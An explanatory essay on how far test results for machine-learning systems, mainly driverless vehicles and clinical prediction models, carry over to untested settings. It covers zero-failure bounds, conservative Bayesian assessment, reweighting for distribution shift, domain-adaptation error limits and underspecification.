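# How far a machine-learning team's judgement of its own system can be trusted outside the conditions it has tested

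## What a team knows about its system, and where that knowledge ends

A machine-learning system is a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. The team that builds the system also tests it, usually runs it in one place for some time, and comes to know it better than anyone else. Customers, regulators and managers then ask the team whether the system will work somewhere else, a question its tests may not have covered.

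HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), an engineering report for the UK Department for Transport, describes a hypothetical company that has tested a low-speed driverless vehicle on roads in Greenwich and Coventry. The company now wants to run the vehicle on a route in Milton Keynes, where it has never driven. HORIBA MIRA would not accept the old tests alone, because a slightly different layout of line markings or an object that reflects radar in an unusual way could change how the vehicle behaves. Inspecting the new route carefully would not be enough either, because the differences that affect the vehicle may seem trivial to a person or go unnoticed.

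However, HORIBA MIRA would accept fewer new tests from a company whose vehicle had already done well in similar places. The Coventry results are therefore some evidence of how the vehicle would perform in Milton Keynes. It is hard to say how strong that evidence is, and whether the company's own engineers are the right people to judge.

### Settings, domains and validation

Operating conditions are everything about a system's surroundings that can change how well it works: its inputs, its users, the equipment, the place, the time and the workflow around it. A setting is one place or context of use, such as a hospital, a city or a customer, with its own mix of operating conditions. A team's domain of operation is the range of operating conditions in which it has run its system and seen the results. A team that ships software to a hundred hospitals but never learns how it performed there has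 not enlarged its domain. Deployment means real use, as opposed to testing. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases on which a team trained or tested a system and the cases that occur in use.

Medical researchers who build clinical prediction models, which estimate a patient's risk of having or developing a disease, distinguish between internal and external validation. Internal validation tests a model on held-out cases from the same source as the training data, while external validation uses cases from elsewhere. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, also count a test on later patients at the same hospital as external. The stricter sense, which matters for Milton Keynes, requires a setting that played no part in development. *Prognosis Research Strategy (PROGRESS) 3*, a paper on research methods, explains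 that internal validation is weak because, when researchers set aside a random part of their own patients, those patients differ from the rest in time and place only by chance.

The usual score in these tests is the AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a model ranks a random positive case, such as a patient with a fracture, above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC does not depend on any cut-off between "treat" and "do not treat", but a hospital that uses the model generally has to pick one. A team can therefore know its AUC quite precisely without knowing how many wrong decisions its model will cause.

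### Why a learned system has no single accuracy

People often speak of a system's accuracy or failure rate as if it were a fixed property, like the weight of a machine. It is really an average over operating conditions, and the mix of conditions belongs to the setting. Divide the cases into n conditions. Let w be the share of cases that fall in a condition and r the system's failure rate in that condition. The overall failure rate R is then

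R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Suppose a driverless vehicle fails on 0.5% of trips in dry daylight and 5% of trips in rain, and these are the only two conditions. In a town where 10% of trips are rainy, the overall failure rate is 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5%, or 0.95%. In a town where half the trips are rainy, the same software has a failure rate of 0.5 × 0.5% + 0.5 × 5%, or 2.75%, which is nearly three times as high.

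A team can lower the r terms by engineering, but it has no control over the w terms, which depend on the new town's weather and passengers. If the team recorded only its overall figure of 0.95%, without noting which trips were wet, it cannot work out how the rainier town would change that figure.

The formula also makes the problem look easier than it is, because it assumes that the failure rate in rain is 5% everywhere. Rain on a well-drained avenue may be quite different for the vehicle from rain on a road with worn markings. A team can split "rain" into finer conditions until each is the same in both towns, but the number of conditions soon becomes unmanageable. HORIBA MIRA gives the example of a driving scenario with 20 parameters, such as lane width, bend radius and the speed of a cyclist. Dividing each into 10 levels produces 10²⁰ combinations. Clever sampling reduces the number of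 tests, though HORIBA MIRA warns against assuming that a team can cut it by a factor of billions without losing coverage. In practice a team works with coarse conditions and has to hope that each is the same in the next place.

Van Calster and colleagues describe a hip-fracture model whose good score depended heavily on the mix of cases. Its developers trained it on hip X-rays from several sites, and it reached an AUC of 0.78 on a randomly held-out part of the data. When researchers matched the fracture and non-fracture cases in the test set on age, sex, body mass index, recent falls and pain, the same model's AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched on hospital factors such as the scanner model and the priority of the order, it fell to 0.52, hardly better than guessing. The model would not necessarily score 0.52 in another hospital, because age and recent falls do help predict fractures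 and matching removes that help. But much of the 0.78 evidently came from which patients were X-rayed on which scanners in the original hospitals, and that pattern may not hold in a hospital with different practices.

The mix of cases can change even when a model stays in the same place. EuroSCORE predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery. In Great Britain and Ireland, at the start of the period from 2001 to 2011, it predicted an average death rate of 5.6%, while the actual rate was 4.1%. By the end, the predicted rate had risen to 7.6% and the actual rate had fallen to 2.8%. Its AUC showed no steady decline over those years, so a team that watched only the AUC would have missed the growing overestimate.

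Teams often report a single number for their system's performance, and part of the reason may be how the field does its research. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) examined 200 papers from leading conferences on language processing and computer vision. Most of the evaluations used test data from the same distribution as the training data, and papers typically gave a single figure without error bars. Hutchinson and colleagues separate evaluations that compare learning algorithms from evaluations that predict how a model will do in an application. One fixed mix of cases is convenient and sensible for comparing two algorithms, but the winning score is a poor guide to how a model will perform in a particular place.

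### The operational profile

Software engineers met the same problem decades ago in programs that did not use machine learning. John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, dealt with it through what he called the operational profile. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, define this as a specification of a program's inputs and their relative frequencies. In a telephony example from slides by Musa (1999), 18% of operations are answered voice calls with no pager involved, 17% are unanswered calls of the same kind, 15% are fax calls, and other operations make up the rest. These shares are the w terms in the formula above.

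Because no one can test every combination of inputs to a serious program, Musa and Ackerman recommend that the team decide what counts as a failure, write down the operational profile, and set a target failure rate. The team then draws test cases in proportion to the profile until the results support the target at a chosen level of confidence. These results allow it to claim a probability of failure-free running, but only in "a probabilistically defined environment", and the claim no longer applies if that environment changes. In the *Introduction* to a handbook of software reliability engineering, Lyu includes the same restriction in the definition of reliability and adds that software can become less reliable when its use changes abruptly, even though it does not wear out.

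A written operational profile, a team's description of how people will use its system, can still be wrong. At Bell Labs, a team used one to drive the tests of a large industrial system and predicted the reliability that users would see. The beta test, a trial before general release, gave a different figure. *Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990) attributes the gap to differences in operational profile. This explanation came after the event from people close to the project, so it calls for some caution, but even a team that had taken the problem seriously apparently misjudged how people would use its system.

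The profile is harder to write for learned systems. A telephone exchange has a list of operations, and a team can count how often each occurs, but there is no such list for photographs of streets or sentences from strangers. The team has to decide which features of the input divide it into conditions, and the hip-fracture case suggests that the make of the scanner would not have been an obvious choice.

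### Conditions of design and conditions of use

Under driving standards, the developer states in advance the conditions in which an automated vehicle is designed to work. These conditions are called the operational design domain, a term from SAE J3016, a standard of the Society of Automotive Engineers. According to BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), they can include limits on weather, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain road features. ASAM's *OpenODD Concept Paper* gives the example of a motorway system designed only for four-lane divided motorways in dry conditions. Guidance from the University of York limits the safety claim to the defined conditions and requires the vehicle to detect when they no longer hold and then reach a safe state.

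A vehicle may be used in places it was not designed for, so HORIBA MIRA adds a second term, the target operating domain, for the actual roads and conditions of a planned service. Its example is a vehicle designed for roundabouts with a radius of 4 to 25 metres. If the planned route has only roundabouts of 4 to 15 metres, the design covers them all. If a survey of the route finds a roundabout of 3.8 metres, the company must change either the vehicle or the route. A small roundabout that the survey misses is a harder problem, and HORIBA MIRA accepts that diligence lowers this risk without removing it.

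The design domain is also different from the domain of operation. A developer can include rain in the design domain before the vehicle has driven in any. When a team says that a new city is "within the design domain", it is saying that it intends the system to work there. A listener would still need to ask whether the team has results from comparable streets.

### Three ways of being outside the domain

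A new setting can fall outside a team's domain of operation because it mixes familiar conditions differently, includes conditions the team never tested, or involves a subject the team cannot itself judge.

A change in the mix of cases is the mildest problem. The team with separate failure rates for dry and wet trips can look up the rainfall in the new town and recalculate, as above. But the mix may not be the only thing that has changed. In a study of models for diagnosing ovarian cancer that Van Calster and colleagues cite, 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, against 10% at other centres. Every model had a lower AUC outside the specialist centres. The different rates of malignancy can't explain this, because AUC compares a random malignant case with a random benign one, however common each is. The patients within each group, or the way clinicians measured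 them, must also have differed.

A team cannot calculate an overall failure rate from its records alone if they leave out a condition the system will meet. Suppose that the new town has 80% dry trips, 10% rainy and 10% snowy, and the vehicle has never driven in snow. The dry and rainy trips contribute 0.9 percentage points to the overall failure rate. Snow could add anything from 0 to 10 points, so the total lies between 0.9% and 10.9%. The records from dry and rainy trips cannot narrow that range without an argument about how snow resembles conditions the team has seen. In this example the team knows that it has no data on snow, but a team can also overlook a condition entirely. HORIBA MIRA mentions volcanic ash, which a developer could properly exclude from the planned service, but only if someone has thought of it. Some conditions should not be excluded even then. If an e-scooter may appear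 in front of the vehicle and require an urgent reaction, HORIBA MIRA wants it inside both domains, even if the developer would prefer to leave it out.

A team faces a different problem when it cannot tell a right output from a wrong one. Van Calster and colleagues describe a test in which seven expert radiologists looked at 100 chest X-rays and marked each for pneumonia. All seven agreed on only 52. A team of software engineers with a pneumonia model cannot settle the other 48. Even if it runs the model in a new hospital for a year and collects every output, the team's domain of operation will not grow, because it cannot tell which outputs were right. It has to rely on specialists and, where they disagree, decide whose judgement to use.

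Within the conditions a team has tested, its skill and its evidence support each other, so there is seldom any need to ask which of them makes its judgement good. Outside those conditions, the team has the same skill but less evidence. The engineers know what went into the training data and have seen the system fail in odd ways, so they may well guess better than an outsider how snow would affect it. But they developed that feel for the system from results in conditions they already know. HORIBA MIRA points out that train drivers in Britain have to qualify on the particular route as well as on the type of train. The railway therefore does not treat general skill as enough, even in drivers who plainly have it. It remains unclear whether a machine-learning team's skill makes its judgement reliable where it has no results, or whether its judgement was reliable only because of the evidence.

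## What a failure-free test record proves

A team's evidence has limits even in the easiest case, where people will use the system in exactly the conditions the team tested. Suppose a team runs 300 trials, drawn in the right proportions from real use, and sees no failures. A system that fails on average once in a thousand trials would also pass all 300 about three times out of four, so the true failure rate may well be above zero. The team can only rule out rates high enough to make 300 trials without a failure very unlikely.

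### The zero-failure bound and the rule of three

Suppose the trials are independent, so that one result does not affect the next, and each fails with the same probability p. The chance that n trials in a row succeed is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If the failure rate were 5%, the chance of 300 clean trials would be about 2 in 10 million. At 1%, it would be 4.9%. So if the true rate were 1% or higher, the team would see a record this good less than 5% of the time. This makes 1% the upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence.

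To find how many clean trials a claim needs, write C for the confidence and R for the chance that a single trial succeeds, which is 1 − p. (In the earlier formula R stood for a failure rate.) The chance of a clean record has to fall to 1 − C, so Rⁿ = 1 − C, and taking logarithms gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

For R = 0.99 and C = 0.95, the formula gives 298.1, so the team needs 299 failure-free trials. For 99% confidence, it would need 459.

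At 95% confidence, n is roughly 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Equivalently, n trials without a failure bound the failure rate at about 3/n, which is called the rule of three. A bound ten times lower takes ten times as many trials. If one trial fails, the 3 becomes about 4.7, and the team needs about 470 trials to support the same 1% bound.

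"95% confidence" means that a system with a 1% failure rate would fail at least once in 95% of such tests. People often misread it as a 95% probability that the failure rate of the system they tested is below 1%. Calculating that probability requires an estimate of how likely a good or bad system was before the test, which the formula doesn't include.

### How far a driverless car would have to drive

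Kalra and Paddock applied this formula to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report. Their benchmark was the death rate on American roads in 2013, when 32,719 people died in nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show at 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 vehicles driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

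That is the most favourable case, because it assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would have to drive to estimate that rate to within 20%. It would have to record about 96 deaths, which is (1.96/0.2)², where 1.96 is the standard multiplier for a 95% interval. At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 vehicles. Safer vehicles would take even longer, because they would have fewer deaths per mile.

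Google's test fleet had by then driven about 1.3 million miles without a death. By the rule of three, that record gives 95% confidence only that the death rate was below about 230 per 100 million miles, a limit more than 200 times the human rate. The absence of deaths therefore couldn't show whether the vehicles were much safer than human drivers or much more dangerous. Driverless fleets have driven far more miles since, but the same calculation applies to their records.

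*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) sets out the assumptions behind the calculation. The chance of a death per mile has to stay constant, so the vehicle cannot change during the test. What happens in one mile must not affect what happens in any other. The mix of roads and traffic in the test has to match the mix in later use.

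Whether a test record counts as failure-free can depend partly on the developer's own judgement. Kalra and Paddock note that developers almost always tested their vehicles with a trained operator ready to take control. When the operator took over, the developer worked out afterwards whether the vehicle would have crashed.

### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

Engineers had reached similar conclusions about aircraft software more than twenty years earlier. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system whose chance of failing during a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. Such a system would run for an average of about 10 billion hours before its first failure. Waiting for that failure would take 1.14 million years with one copy on test and 114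 years with 10,000 copies, and cost rarely allows more than ten.

Butler and Finelli also asked whether a team could save time by extrapolating from its progress in removing bugs. Reliability growth models do this by fitting a curve to the falling failure rate and extending it. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed the first six bugs. On the fitted curve, the program would meet the target once they had removed 23 bugs, but it would have to run for about 340,000 years before they found the last one.

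Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive few inputs in use but can process them quickly in a test. If a system gets one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years shrink to 1.3 years. Many learned systems are like this. For example, a model that reads X-rays can work through a year's scans much faster than a hospital produces them. But Butler and Finelli point out that the tester also has to check each answer, which often takes longer than running the program. For X-rays, a radiologist has to do the checking.

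According to Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), if an observer knows only that a program has run for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s). After 1,000 failure-free hours, there is a 50% chance of another 1,000 and a 10% chance of another 9,000. The observer would need to have seen a billion failure-free hours to have a 50% chance of a billion more.

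Littlewood and Strigini also considered whether a developer's history could supply the evidence that testing could not. Suppose a development method has succeeded on all n of its earlier projects and nothing else is known about it. The chance that it succeeds on the next one is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so eight successes out of eight give 90%. This is useful evidence, but far too weak to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours. It also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and they knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

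These results concern extremely low failure rates, and many systems have easier targets. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidance that never let designers assume safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Supporting that figure at 95% confidence would take about 30,000 failure-free demands, which is a lot of testing but possible. A team that wants to show an error rate below 1% needs only 299 failure-free trials, provided the system is used under the conditions tested.

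### Adding what the team knew before the test

A team usually knows something about its system before testing it. Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge as a prior, which states how probable each failure rate was before the test and is then updated with the results. But a complete prior assigns a probability to every possible rate, and hardly anyone has grounds for that much detail. When a test produces few failures or none, the conclusion depends heavily on those details.

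Conservative Bayesian inference is meant to avoid this problem. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies a version of it to driverless cars. The assessor first names an engineering target ε, such as a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers, and then states a confidence θ that the vehicle met this target before any road testing. The assessor also sets a lower limit on the rate, because tyres and engines sometimes fail however good the software is.

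Infinitely many priors agree with these statements. The method uses whichever of them gives the lowest confidence, after the test, that the failure rate is below the required bound p. When the test is clean, the least favourable prior puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε and the remaining 1 − θ on a rate just too high to accept. The confidence after n clean miles is then

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

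Zhao and colleagues calculated how many miles without a death an assessor would need to be 95% confident that a system's death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Their target for the system was a rate 100 times lower than the human one. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the system meets this target needs 69 million miles, while one who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million lies between the two.

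The reason is easier to see in terms of odds. A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. The first assessor starts at 9 to 1, so the test only has to slightly more than double the odds. The second starts at 1 to 9, so the test has to multiply the odds by 171. In Kalra and Paddock's calculation, which uses no prior knowledge, 69 million clean miles would give a confidence of only about 53%. That is a different kind of confidence, but the comparison shows how much the first assessor relies on what he or she believed before the test.

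That is a strong belief, since the assessor must be 90% confident, before any road testing, that the vehicle is 100 times safer than a human driver. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on a simple safety subsystem that can stop the vehicle without machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. The assessor would also ask how many similarly verified systems had later proved sound. In their 2019 paper, Zhao and colleagues concede that nobody has worked out how to support strong enough beliefs for driverless cars. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, think expert judgement will inevitably keep an important role. Assessors who use conservative Bayesian inference still rely on that judgement, but they must state it as a number that others can dispute.

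With only these assertions, no amount of failure-free driving supports a claim that the vehicle is better than the target ε. After one death, an assessor with θ = 90% needs 3.88 billion miles to support a bound of 0.412 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a standard prior that treats all rates as equally likely. The requirement is this high because, in the least favourable case, a vehicle that meets its target is almost perfect, so a death is strong evidence that it has not met the target.

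A cautious prior doesn't make up for a record that lacks detail. A driverless car may have a monitor that decides when to overrule the driving software. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger, but some logs record only that a failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that an assessor who tries to use such logs conservatively may still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

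### What an update does to the record

Teams keep changing their systems, so the assumption of a fixed system seldom holds for long. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Koopman (2025) warns that each software update may invalidate earlier experience, and that updates may come every week. Kalra and Paddock's fleet of 100 vehicles would drive 420,000 miles in a week. If only the current version's miles counted, a week without a death would put an upper bound on the death rate of about 650 times the human rate.

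Throwing away the older miles each week would be too strict, because most updates leave most of the system unchanged. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program. The only way they saw to gain confidence in a fix was to run the program for a long time without a failure caused by the fix.

Zhao and colleagues calculated how many of an old version's test miles a team can count as evidence for a new version. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a failure, enough for the 95% claim above, and the assessor has some confidence that the new version is no worse.

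| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

One percentage point of doubt therefore adds 19 million miles to the testing required. If the assessor is only 80% confident that the new version is no worse than the old one, the new version needs more miles than the old one did from the start. This is because the assessor could claim 90% confidence that the old version met the target, but can claim only that the new one is probably no worse than the old. The same figures apply when the software stays the same and the vehicle moves to a new city, if the claim is that the new city is no more dangerous for this vehicle. A team that says it is "fairly sure" of this may therefore save no testing.

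If an assessor has any doubt about the new version, extra failure-free miles by the old one eventually reduce the assessor's confidence in the new one. A very long failure-free record suggests that the old version was almost perfect. In the least favourable case, the assessor's remaining doubt is that the team replaced an almost perfect version with an unacceptable one, and more failure-free miles by the old version do not reduce that doubt.

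Improvement with earlier updates does not prove that the latest update is also an improvement. Zhao and colleagues applied growth models to 51 months of data on Waymo's disengagements, the occasions when a human driver took over from the software. The models gave a reasonable forecast of the distance to the next disengagement, about 7,000 to 8,000 miles. However, if the most recent update had broken the trend, the forecast could not reflect this until the next disengagement. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend such forecasts for planning tests, but not for deciding whether a vehicle is safe.

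If a simple, unchanging safety subsystem prevents most accidents, there is a stronger case for counting miles driven by earlier versions of the system. The overall accident rate may then stay roughly constant while the learned parts change. Zhao and colleagues accept this as a first approximation, but caution that changing the learned parts also changes which failures the subsystem has to catch.

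### Failures that come in clusters

The upper bound on the failure rate also assumes that trials are independent, but failures can cluster. A vehicle that misreads the road in low sun will probably go on misreading it until the sun moves or the road turns. A long stretch without failures is therefore weaker evidence than the same number of independent miles would be. Suppose, as an extreme case, that trials come in runs of ten and every trial in a run has the same result. The 300 clean trials then amount to 30 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 10%.

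Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow for correlation between tests by treating the chance of a failure immediately after another failure as a separate unknown. Narrowing the conditions only partly helps. Salako and Muhammad describe a record limited to one software version on dry city streets by day, at junctions with traffic lights and within a narrow range of speeds. They still call independence approximate "at best", because one decision by the vehicle's software can affect the next.

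### Counting less serious failures

If deaths are too rare to count, a team can count something more common. In 2013, American drivers had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles a driverless fleet would need to drive for each measure.

| Aim, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Injuries | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no worse than human drivers, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
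| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a rate 20% better than human drivers* | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

*With an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

The 100 vehicles could drive 1.6 million miles in a month. These numbers make testing practical, and the results are direct evidence about crashes and injuries. To use them as evidence about deaths, a team has to assume that a driverless car's crashes are as likely to kill as a human driver's. On American roads there were about 174 reported crashes for each death. Driverless cars that had half as many crashes as human drivers, each three times as likely to be fatal, would look much safer by crash count but kill 50% more people. That could happen if the software were very good at avoiding minor collisions in slow traffic but sometimes failed to recognise a pedestrian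 when the car was moving fast.

The human figures are also less certain for minor events. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 60% of crashes and 25% of injuries go unreported, so a company that records every scrape would compare badly with human drivers, who do not report all of theirs. Koopman notes that companies also have an incentive to choose a baseline that favours them, for example by comparing driving in low-risk conditions with a human average that includes high-risk ones.

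Disengagements are more frequent still, but they are a less reliable sign of safety. Zhao and colleagues call it wrong and potentially dangerous to treat them as a measure of safety, partly because companies may then work on reducing disengagements instead of accidents. As the software improves, the human driver may also come to trust it more and be slower to take over when it makes a mistake. The number of disengagements can therefore fall because the vehicle drives better or because its driver is paying less attention.

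## Why a result from narrow conditions does not carry over by itself

The bounds in the previous section apply only when people use a system in the conditions the team tested. Real use almost always includes other conditions. Even if these account for only a few cases in a hundred, they change what the team can claim.

### What an untested share does to the failure rate

The first section worked out a range for a vehicle that had never driven in snow, and the same reasoning gives a general formula. If a share q of the cases in deployment comes from conditions the team never tested, and the system fails at a rate e on all other cases, the overall failure rate lies somewhere between

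(1 − q)e and (1 − q)e + q

If e is 1% and q is 5%, the range runs from 0.95% to 5.95%.

The range is always q wide, whatever the value of e. More tests in the old conditions make e more certain, and better engineering can lower it, but even a system that never failed in those conditions would have a range from 0 to 5%. No number of trials in the old conditions can therefore assure a customer that the overall failure rate is below 2%. If the team ran sixty trials in the new conditions without a failure, the rule of three would limit the failure rate there to about 5% at 95% confidence. The new conditions would then add at most 0.25 percentage points to the overall failure rate, and the range would shrink to between 0.95% and 1.2%.

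The upper end is a worst case, since few systems fail on every unfamiliar case. It also depends on q, the untested share, which the team may have got wrong. If q is actually 10%, the upper end rises to 10.9%.

Even when a test includes a rare condition, the overall score can hide how badly the system does in it. Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues point out in *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models* (2021) that a standard test gives every case equal weight, so the score is least sensitive to failures in rare conditions. If a condition makes up 0.5% of the test cases and the model fails on every one, its accuracy drops by half a percentage point, and the team may never investigate. In a setting where the same condition makes up 20% of cases, those failures would lower accuracy by 20 points. The score also doesn't reflect how serious each error is, so misclassifying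 a pedestrian lowers a driverless car's score no more than misclassifying a can on the street.

### Reweighting old results to fit a new mix

If the new setting contains only conditions the team has tested, but in different proportions, the team can correct for the change. It weights each test case by the share of that case's condition in the new setting divided by its share in the test. The weighted average of the results then estimates the failure rate in the new setting. This is the weighted sum from the first section, applied case by case.

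The method works well when the test includes plenty of cases from every condition. Suppose a team has records of 1,000 trips, only 10 of them wet, and wants to operate in a town where half the trips are wet. Each wet trip gets a weight of 0.5/0.01, or 50, while each dry trip gets a weight of about 0.5. The ten wet trips now determine half of the result, and each failure among them adds 5 percentage points to the estimated failure rate. If all ten succeeded, the estimated failure rate in rain would be zero, but a vehicle that fails on a quarter of its wet trips would still have about a 6% chance of completing ten in a row.

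A result in Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, makes it possible to put a number on this loss. Their limit on the error of a weighted estimate depends on the number of cases m, the share β of each condition in the test, and the weight α of each condition in the final estimate. It is as loose as the limit for an unweighted sample of this size:

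m / (α₁²/β₁ + α₂²/β₂ + …)

For the 1,000 trips, this is 1,000 / (0.5²/0.99 + 0.5²/0.01), or about 40. For this limit, then, the 1,000 trips count as only about 40 trips taken in the new setting's mix of weather. The sum in the formula is smallest when the test has the same mix as the new setting, and it grows without limit as β approaches zero for any condition that occurs there.

When β is zero, as it is for snow if the team has no snowy trips, there are no cases to reweight. Software that reweights the existing cases without checking for this will still produce a figure, but it will be an estimate for a town without snow.

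Like the weighted sum, reweighting assumes that each kind of case has the same failure rate in both places. Researchers make a similar assumption, called covariate shift, when they train a model for a new setting. The inputs may change, but any given input has the same chance of each right answer as before. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) covers a learner that has labelled examples (ones with the right answer attached) from the old setting but only unlabelled ones from the new. It proves that covariate shift does not guarantee success unless the inputs in the two settings are also similar and some single model does well in both. It also describes pairs of tasks that look identical in the learner's data, though reweighting the training examples greatly improves the result in one and badly damages it in the other. The proofs concern training,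 but a team that reweights old test results without labels from the new setting has no better way to check its assumptions than the learner does.

### A limit on the error in the new setting

The best-known theoretical limit on how much worse a model can do in a new setting also comes from Ben-David and colleagues. They call the old setting the source and the new one the target. Leaving out a term for sampling error, the limit is

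target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ

The source error is how often the model is wrong in the old setting, which the team can measure with ordinary tests.

The d in the formula is the divergence, which measures differences between the source and target inputs that models of the team's kind can detect. Any two models that the team's learning method could produce will disagree on some share of the source inputs and some share of the target inputs. Half the divergence is the largest gap between those two shares, over all possible pairs of models. Suppose that 5% of the target inputs are snowy, that none of the source inputs are, and that two models give the same answers except in snow, where they always disagree. They disagree on none of the source inputs and 5% of the target inputs, so the untested snowy share makes half the divergence at least 5 percentage points.

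The last term, λ, is the lowest total of source error and target error that any single model of this kind can achieve. If λ is large, no model of this kind works well in both settings, and success in the source is a poor guide to success in the target.

The proof is short. The team's model can be wrong on a target case only if the best joint model is also wrong or the two models disagree. Its target error is therefore at most the best joint model's target error plus the share of target cases on which the two disagree. That share is at most the share of source cases on which they disagree plus half the divergence. The models can disagree on a source case only if at least one of them is wrong, so the share of source cases on which they disagree is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these bounds gives the limit.

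A team can estimate the divergence without knowing any right answers in the new setting, by collecting inputs from both settings and training a second model to tell which setting each input came from. If that model does no better than guessing, models of its kind can't tell the inputs apart. Ben-David and colleagues tried this with Amazon product reviews, where the task was to tell positive reviews from negative ones. They trained on reviews of books, DVDs, electronics or kitchenware and tested on reviews of clothing. Models trained on products with a higher estimated divergence from clothing made more errors, which is consistent with the theory, so the theory could help rank the sources. But for books and DVDs the estimated divergence alone was well above 0.5, the error rate of a coin toss, so the theory could not give a useful error rate for clothing.

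Estimating λ is harder because it includes the best joint model's error in the target, and measuring that requires right answers from the target. A team with enough of those could test its own model there. Ben-David and colleagues ignored λ in the review experiment because they reasoned that a single model could probably do well on all products by treating positive words as positive. That seems sensible for reviews, but it is a judgement about language that they did not derive from the unlabelled data.

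Similar inputs do not guarantee a small λ. Two hospitals could have X-rays that look exactly alike but radiologists who would give different diagnoses for 20% of the images. Any model would be wrong on each of those images at one hospital or the other, so λ would be at least 20% even though the divergence is zero. A team that compared only the images would find no difference between the hospitals. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) likewise concludes from the formula that bringing the two sets of inputs closer together may not be enough if no model does well on both.

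The formula gives an upper limit on error, and a model may do much better than that limit. Researchers have also found empirical relationships between accuracy in the old and new conditions that sometimes support closer forecasts. The team can measure the source error and roughly estimate the divergence, but its data cannot support a claim about λ. That claim has to rest on knowledge of the subject or on labelled cases from the new setting.

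Even a small number of labelled cases from the new setting can be more useful than a large amount of old data. Ben-David and colleagues calculated how best to combine the two in training, using values close to those in the review experiment. Under their theory, once the learner has about 3,130 labelled examples from the new setting, it should ignore the old data altogether, even if the supply is infinite. This is because the old data are biased, and adding more of them does not remove the bias.

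### Models that agree on the test and differ elsewhere

Test results can also fail to carry over because training finds a model that fits the examples, and often many different models fit them equally well. Keevers (2019), in *Cross-validation is insufficient for model validation*, illustrates this with crops grown in sunny and dark patches with different amounts of fertiliser. Because the design is unbalanced, two models fit the data well. In one, yield rises steadily with fertiliser, and the sunny patch has a fixed advantage. In the other, yield follows an S-shaped curve as fertiliser increases, and sunlight makes no difference. The two models predict different yields for a heavily fertilised dark patch, and the existing data are not enough to tell which is right.

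Machine-learning researchers call this problem underspecification. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), Alex D'Amour and colleagues measured it with fifty image classifiers. All fifty used the ResNet-50 design and were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They differed only in the random seed, a number that fixes the model's starting values and the order of its training examples.

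The standard deviation of the fifty models' accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on the ordinary ImageNet test and 2.4 points on pixelated versions of the test images. If the scores followed a bell curve, the best and worst models would typically be about half a point apart on the ordinary test and 11 points apart on the pixelated images. A team that trained one of these models and tested it in the usual way would not know where its model fell in that 11-point range. Choosing the model with the highest ordinary score would probably not help, because those scores were nearly equal.

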